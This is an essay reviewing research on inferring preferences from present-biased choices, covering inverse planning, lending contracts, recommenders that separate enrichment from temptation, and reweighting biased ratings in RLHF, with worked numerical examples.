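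For discounters who made random errors, learning the bias raised the share of reward earned by more than 20 percentage points compared with assuming only random errors. But the network planned imperfectly. When the walkers were optimal, the network that learned from known rewards earned 86.9%, compared with 98.1% for the exact planner. The exact planner's share fell to 47.7%, however, for naive discounters with random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that observers would need something between a fixed model of the bias and a completely flexible one.

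Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, avoided the problem of imperfect learning by calculating exact posterior probabilities in small tasks. They created 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible sets of rewards. They simulated people with various biases, including a fixed form of hyperbolic discounting, and observed up to 30 steps of behaviour at a time. They also ran tests on a small grid and a driving task.

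Treating a biased person as someone who only makes random errors could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. If 64 sets of rewards are equally likely at the start, an observer who ignores the behaviour gives the true set a probability of 1/64. An observer with the wrong model can end up giving it a lower probability, because each new observation makes them more confident in the wrong answer.

An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. In many cases, an observer who had the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed only random errors. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a planning horizon of a few steps, was also less harmful than ignoring short-sightedness. These results don't establish that rough values of p and β are enough when the bias is occasional, because Chan and colleagues didn't simulate a bias that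 comes and goes. The example of the person who takes the 6 on 60% of days shows that a modest error in p can reverse a close ranking.

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make a person's values easier to infer if the observer models it correctly. Their driving task had four possible sets of rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when they cared more about speed, so the observer's uncertainty fell by half.

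Occasional bias can help in the same way. If an unbiased person who makes no errors always waits for the later reward rather than take 6 now, the observer learns only that the later reward is worth more than 6.3. If a person with p = 0.3 and β = 0.5 waits on only 70% of days, the observer also learns that the reward is worth less than 12.6.

### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, argue that an observer who only watches cannot detect some biases. Their simulated users have either confirmation bias, which makes them give less weight to evidence against what they already believe, or a fixed distortion in how they perceive results. The users repeatedly choose among options that succeed with unknown probabilities, and the observer sees the choices but not the results. The paper does not study present bias.

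Watching a user's choices cannot reveal a fixed distortion. To a user who overlooks half of all successes, an option that succeeds 80% of the time seems to succeed 40% of the time. They therefore behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option actually succeeds 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of watching can tell two such users apart. In their simulations, statistical classifiers with up to 800 choices per user were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

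The observer can expose confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon stops choosing it, but one with confirmation bias explains the failures away and continues. In the simulations, this reliably distinguished the two types after 16 rounds when the observer forced the user to keep choosing the option, and after 27 when the user was free to stop.

Biechy and colleagues prove that observation fails for the fixed distortion and that intervention works for confirmation bias. Because these are different biases, the results don't show that intervention is better than observation in general. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias, and forced failures don't always reveal a fixed distortion. The user who overlooks half of all successes still perceives every failure correctly, so they respond to failures just like their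 unbiased counterpart. No human users took part, and Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating results for real people should be strictly prohibited.

Present bias can go undetected in a similar way. Suppose a reward tomorrow is worth 10 units to a person who is always biased with β = 0.5, and 5 units to an unbiased person. If the observer only sees them choose between something now and that reward tomorrow, the two people will always make the same choices. Postponing both rewards by a day would distinguish them, though making the rewards fail would not. After the postponement, the biased person would choose the reward the day after tomorrow over 6 units tomorrow, while the unbiased person would still choose the 6. This requires no deception, because the observer can deliver exactly what each person chooses.

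## Acting on the corrected preferences

Suppose an adviser (a friend, a bank or a piece of software) has checked the estimates and concluded that present bias makes someone take 6 units now instead of 10 tomorrow on 30% of days. Before acting on these lapses, the adviser has to decide which of the person's rankings to follow, because on those days the person does prefer the 6.

### The case for long-run preferences

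The simplest argument for helping the person wait is that on 70% of days they would rather wait than make the hasty choice. An adviser who helps them wait is therefore acting on the view they usually hold.

This argument depends on p, however. If the same person were biased on 90% of days, counting days would favour the 6, even with the same rewards. A better argument is that when neither reward is immediate, the person chooses the 10 even on a biased day, however high p is. A biased person therefore wants to be impatient only about today's reward, and on any earlier day they would have refused to make that exception.

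### When the impatient moment is right

Counting days is also wrong in principle. Someone who is free of pain nine days out of ten isn't a better judge on those nine days of whether to take a painkiller on the tenth. Similarly, the women mentioned earlier who changed their minds about anaesthesia during labour weren't better judges of it beforehand.

With more than two options, counting may not give an answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes 23 voters who each rank three options. Twelve of them prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A, so every option loses to another by a majority. Three well-known voting rules each put a different option first. The paper is about combining different people's views, but the 23 rankings could equally belong to one person choosing between reading, exercise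 and television on 23 evenings. Occasional bias avoids this problem because it involves only two rankings and treats one as the standard.

People's advance preferences are a better guide than a count of days, but they can miss a need that people didn't foresee. In the earlier party example, the immediate reward is worth 12 instead of 6. Waiting for the delayed reward of 10, which is worth 9.5 today, then leaves the person 2.5 units worse off, whereas waiting on a biased day leaves them 3.5 units better off. An adviser who sees them reach for the immediate reward should therefore make them wait only if the probability that bias is the cause exceeds 42%. If the alternative explanation is an emergency that makes the reward worth 20, the probability has to exceed 75%.

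The earlier calculation that a "now" choice was 99.8% likely to be biased used a fixed value of 6 for the immediate reward. An adviser has to allow separately for parties and emergencies, when that value may be different.

### Opposite verdicts on the same loan

The direction of a correction can depend on the standard used to judge people's choices. In 2010, Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi argued that competing lenders offer present-biased borrowers good terms for early repayment and penalise them for paying late. The borrowers expect to repay early but don't. Judged by their long-run preferences, they borrow too much and repay too late.

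In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Siddharth Chatterjee and Daniel Garrett study a similar market. The borrower is the one described earlier, whose preferences are consistent but who privately learns a new discount factor each period. At least two lenders compete, and the borrower commits to one contract for three or more periods. Each period, the borrower tells the lender how patient they are, and the contract then sets how much they can spend. The lenders know how often borrowers are patient, but the borrower may overestimate it.

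Chatterjee and Garrett see no obvious long-run self in this model whose wishes could serve as the standard for judging a contract. They instead use the discount factors that the borrower turns out to have. By that standard, the borrower often spends too late.

A small example shows how the verdict changes. A borrower has 100 units to spend over three periods at no interest, and their enjoyment in each period is the square root of what they spend. Their discount factor is always 0.475, but they are practically certain that it will be 0.95 from the second period on. As noted earlier, such a borrower behaves like a fully naive person, in this case with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95. The first row of the table shows the contract that competition produces, calculated with Chatterjee and Garrett's formula, and the other two rows show the best spending plan by each standard.

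| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive contract | 47 | 43 | 10 |
| Best by long-run preferences (0.95 throughout) | 37 | 33 | 30 |
| Best by the borrower's actual discount factor (0.475) | 78 | 18 | 4 |

The borrower spends too much in the first period by the long-run standard, but far too little by the other. Two regulators who agreed on every fact about this borrower's behaviour could therefore try to change that spending in opposite directions if they used different standards.

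The lenders shift spending from the first period to the second so that they can offer more generous terms for a patient borrower. These terms make the contract look attractive when the borrower signs, and they cost the lenders nothing because the lenders know that the borrower will turn out to be impatient. But if the terms were too generous, even an impatient borrower would take them. The more an impatient borrower can spend in the second period, the more generous the patient terms can be before this happens.

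Daniel Gottlieb and Xingtan Zhang found earlier that the timing of spending becomes nearly efficient by the long-run standard when contracts last for many periods. Chatterjee and Garrett show that, by their own standard, a loss often remains however long the contract lasts.

This result holds even if borrowers know exactly how often they will be patient. A three-period contract that gives each type of borrower different terms still makes all but the least patient spend too late. Lenders can't observe patience directly, so they delay patient borrowers' spending to stop less patient ones from claiming the same terms. Impatient borrowers still pay a penalty. In one example with discount factors of 0.5 and 1 and an interest rate of 50% per period, an impatient borrower's remaining payout is worth 13% less than a patient borrower's.

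When beliefs are correct, a regulator who, like the lenders, can't observe borrowers' patience can't make borrowers better off on average, because competition has already produced the best contract possible. A penalty for late repayment therefore doesn't by itself show that lenders are exploiting anyone. The paper is a first draft, and because it is purely theoretical, it can't establish how many real borrowers resemble the ones in the model.

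The 6-or-10 example has the same conflict on a smaller scale. As calculated earlier, removing Tuesday's 6 makes a person with occasional bias about 1 unit better off, valued on Monday, and a person with a new discount factor each period 0.36 units worse off. If an adviser can't tell which type a person is, removing it is worthwhile on average when the chance that the person has occasional bias is above 26%. But it would still harm everyone of the second type, which is a reason to let people decide for themselves.

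### Are there true preferences to find?

AI developers face a version of this dispute when they train language models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Conitzer and colleagues point out that these methods assume people's preferences reflect a true reward function, apart from some noise. They ask how the judgements people express relate to their actual preferences.

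Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, assume that people have true preferences that bias can hide, but they also ask what it means to recover a "true" preference that a person neither expresses nor acts on. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, try to stay neutral by defining the value of a film or video as whatever the user genuinely wants to get from it. This definition fits almost any theory of what is good for people, but it gives an observer no independent way to check what the user genuinely wants. Some people may also have no settled view about how much television they want to watch until someone asks them.

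One response is to give the adviser a more modest job. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must put the client's interests before their own, but doesn't need a theory of the client's deepest values to do so. Suppose a client calls in a panic to cancel a savings plan. A good adviser asks whether anything has changed, reminds the client why they made the plan and then follows the client's instructions. Similarly, an adviser who notices that someone keeps planning to wait and then takes the 6 can point out the conflict and ask the person to settle it.

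The person has to settle it because consistency alone doesn't favour either side. Someone who always planned to take the 6, and always did, would also be consistent.

The duty of loyalty matters because the same estimates are useful to people who want to exploit the bias. If a shop knew on which days a customer was biased, it could save its most tempting offers for those days. The more accurate the estimates, the more an adviser who earns money from a person's lapses can harm that person.

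Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of help. Horter and colleagues cite research in which people, in some circumstances, preferred machines to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. But an intention someone has just tried to put into words is easier to identify than a long-run preference they are acting against.

### Recommending what people value

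Most recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos, learn from what users click on and watch. Anwar and colleagues separate two reasons for choosing an item: its enrichment u, which is the value the user gets from it, and its temptation v, which is its immediate appeal. A user picks the option with the highest choice score,

λu + (1 − λ)v,

where λ is the weight they give to enrichment. When they rate an item afterwards, they use the same formula with a higher λ, because people usually think more carefully about a rating than about what to watch. The options include an alternative outside the platform, such as going to bed.

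The table gives invented values for five options, with λ = 0.25 for choices and 0.75 for ratings.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Outside option: gambling | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | – |
| Outside option: studying | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | – |

From clicks alone, we can infer at most the choice scores, which don't separate enrichment from temptation. The documentary's score of 3.5 could also belong to an item with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 4. The rating provides a second equation. If C is the choice score and R the rating score, the enrichment in this example is (3R − C)/2, which gives 8 for the documentary and 2 for the cat video. If people rated items as impulsively as they chose them, the ratings would add no information.

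In practice, the platform doesn't know the weights either. Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights and the items' values together, by finding the combination that best fits both the clicks and the ratings. They assume that the choice scores of outside options follow a bell-shaped distribution, and that the platform can find out how enriching those options are on average, for example through short surveys.

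The most enriching item isn't always a good recommendation, because the user may not choose it. One of the authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

In the table, a user who would otherwise gamble ignores the documentary, gambles and gains only 1 unit. The cat video would keep them from gambling and give them 2 units, and the science show would give them 6. For a user who would otherwise study, the documentary is the best recommendation because they ignore it, study and gain 9. Adding options can also do harm. If the platform offers the gambler both the show and the cat video, they pick the cat video and gain 2 units instead of 6.

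Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend the item with the highest value of

P(user chooses it) × its enrichment + P(user doesn't) × average enrichment of the outside options.

They prove that doing this separately in each round also gives the best total over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at the time.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each system recommended items for 50 rounds. The method gave users more enrichment than systems that relied on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone, even when it had to estimate the values from past behaviour. When the outside options were more tempting and less enriching than the platform, the click-based system did better than the ratings-based one, as it does for the gambler in the table.

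A further test used real ratings from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. The data contain no clicks, so Anwar and colleagues simulated them from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that temptation did not influence the ratings. Their method again did best, but the films it recommended were chosen by simulated viewers who followed the fitted model, so the result supports the method only if the model is right.

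They cite a Twitter experiment by Smitha Milli and colleagues as evidence from real users. People were more satisfied with political tweets selected according to their stated preferences than with those selected to maximise engagement. This supports the idea that engagement is a poor measure of value, although it doesn't test the proposed method of estimating temptation.

Neither of their tests includes a fleeting present bias. Each user's λ stays the same, and an item's temptation doesn't depend on its timing, so postponing all the options wouldn't make a user more patient. One could model a fleeting bias by setting λ to 0.25 on 30% of days and to 1 on the others. The gambler would then watch the documentary on unbiased days and gamble on biased ones, gaining 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 units on average. The science show gives 6 units every day, so it is slightly better. The documentary would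 be better if the bias were active on fewer than 29% of days.

A system that used the average λ of 0.775 would wrongly predict that the user always watches the documentary and gains 8 units. A system that could recognise biased days, perhaps from the user's earlier choices, could recommend the show on those days and the documentary on the rest, for an average gain of 7.4 units.

### Training on ratings that may be biased

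Horter and colleagues deal with biased judgements in RLHF by trusting some ratings less than others. The usual reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(α(r_A − r_B)),

where r is the true reward of an answer and α, as in softmax choice, sets how reliably people pick the better one. Horter and colleagues call this parameter β, but it has nothing to do with present bias. Most developers use the same α for every rating. Here, a second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rating reflects a cognitive bias. The α for that rating is then

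α = σ(k(θ − D)).

In the larger of the two tests, k is 30 and θ is 0.4. A rating with D = 0.2 gets an α of 0.998, one with D = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with D = 0.6 gets 0.002, so that last rating has almost no effect on the reward model.

For example, suppose three people out of four prefer a biased answer to a better one. With α fixed at 1, the best-fitting reward for the biased answer is 1.1 higher than for the better one. If the judge gives those three ratings a D of 0.6 and the fourth a D of 0.2, the better answer's reward is about 5.6 higher.

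The larger test used questions from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, in which a manager has to make a decision. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping and turned each remaining test into a choice between an unbiased and a biased answer. They then simulated people who usually preferred the biased one. The table shows how often a small language model, Mistral 7B, gave the unbiased answer to 2,900 new questions. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

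| Simulated ratings that favour the biased answer | Trained with fixed α | Trained with adjusted α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed α, training exaggerated the raters' bias. The raters chose the better answer a quarter of the time, but the model almost never did, because training pushes it towards whichever answer has the higher reward. If raters were biased only 30% of the time and made no other errors, most ratings would favour the better answer, and even an ordinary reward model would rank it first. The method therefore helps most when bias affects most of the ratings.

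A second language model also improved, from 45.8% to 60.0%. In a smaller test on a different set of questions, the method reached 49.2%, compared with about 10% for a fixed α. The method's score was 8.3 percentage points higher than the model's score before training, but with only 21 test questions the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training on the larger set had little effect on scores in a general test of truthfulness.

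The method depends on examining the person's answer as well as the question. If someone gives an unbiased answer to a question that misleads most people, their rating is especially informative. In the smaller test, using only the judge's assessment of the question gave 9.4% unbiased answers, no better than a fixed α, while using only its assessment of the chosen answer gave 54.6%.

It also depends on a good judge. For the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed α. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 percentage point. The judge was systematically wrong on some biases, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where to reverse its verdicts. For present bias, whoever labelled such examples would first have to decide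 which impatient choices were mistakes.

### Ignoring a choice or correcting it

Lowering α makes a suspect choice count for less, but it doesn't change which option the choice favours. With a model of occasional bias, we can instead infer what the choice implies about the person's preferences. If a person with β = 0.5 takes the 6 on a biased day and makes no random errors, the later reward must be worth less than 12.6. Ignoring the choice would lose this information. Treating it as evidence that the person prefers to wait would be worse, because they might also have taken the 6 if the later reward were worth only 5.

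An adviser who ignores suspect choices doesn't need to know how strong the bias is. This works well when the adviser can identify the biased choices and enough unbiased ones remain. If someone is always biased, there are no unbiased choices, so the adviser has to correct for the bias instead.

It can also produce the preference that the adviser expects to find. Imagine an unbiased person who is indifferent between 6 now and a later reward, and takes the 6 half the time. If the judge treats every impatient choice as biased, only the decisions to wait count, and the adviser concludes that the person strongly prefers to wait. In the tests by Horter and colleagues, the right answer was known in advance, but in choices between now and later it is in dispute.

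Like the recommender, this method hasn't been tested on a present bias that comes and goes. Hyperbolic discounting is one of the biases in the set by Malberg and colleagues, so the larger test presumably included some questions about it. But no human raters took part, and the simulated ratings didn't come from individuals whose bias was active on some days and absent on others.

Automatic correction may be especially unreliable for this bias. In *CogBias* (2026), instructions meant to reduce bias lowered three language models' average accuracy on questions about hyperbolic discounting from 42.8% to 21.8%, though they improved accuracy on some other biases, such as framing effects. *CogBias* suggests that the instructions may interfere with valid rules of thumb for decisions about time and money. These figures measure the models' own answers, not how well a model can judge people's ratings,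 but they are a reason to test a model on this bias before trusting it.

### Asking, offering and allowing exceptions

An adviser can avoid many of these problems by asking the person what they want. The best time to ask is a calm moment well before the immediate reward is available, because even a biased person then gives their long-run ranking. To allow for real needs, the adviser can ask about particular circumstances, such as whether the plan should still apply if a friend is having a party. It also helps to ask again afterwards, because a calm person may underestimate a pain or craving they will feel later.

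Anwar and colleagues suggest letting users choose at the start between their recommender and one that maximises engagement. They expect users always to choose theirs, because it serves the goals of the self that makes the choice. But that depends on when the choice takes effect. If it takes effect immediately, a person who is present-biased that evening might choose the engagement-maximising system because they want to be entertained now. If it took effect only from the next day, their bias would affect both systems equally, and they would choose by their long-run preferences.

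Once the person has said what they want, the adviser can offer a commitment instead of imposing one. People who know they are biased can accept it, and those with good reasons for their impatience can refuse. But naive people will refuse too, and in the pawnshop experiment described earlier, structured repayments also benefited borrowers who wouldn't have chosen them. The adviser can reduce this problem by showing people their own record before making the offer, such as "you planned to wait ten times and gave in three times".

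A commitment should also have a way out, though it is hard to make one that is easy enough to use for real needs and still deters lapses. On a biased day, taking the 6 looks 1.25 units better than waiting, while on an unbiased party day, taking the 12 is 2.5 units better. If overriding the commitment requires an immediate effort worth 2 units, such as filling in a tedious form, the person will do it for the party but not for an ordinary temptation. They will also readily do it in an emergency worth 20 units.

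A fee paid the next day works less well, because a biased person gives it only half its proper weight. In this example, the fee would have to be above 2.63 units to prevent lapses and below 2.63 to let the person go to the party, so no fee can do both. Even the form fails if the temptation is strong enough. When the immediate reward is worth 8 on a biased day, taking it looks better by 3.25 units, so the person fills in the form.

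The adviser can learn from these exceptions. Suppose the adviser is 80% sure that a person's impatience comes from bias. The person overrides the commitment and says a week later that they would do it again. If people say this after 10% of biased choices and 90% of choices that met a real need, the probability of bias falls to 31%. That is below the 42% needed to justify holding the person back when the alternative explanation for their impatience is a party, so next time the adviser should let them go.
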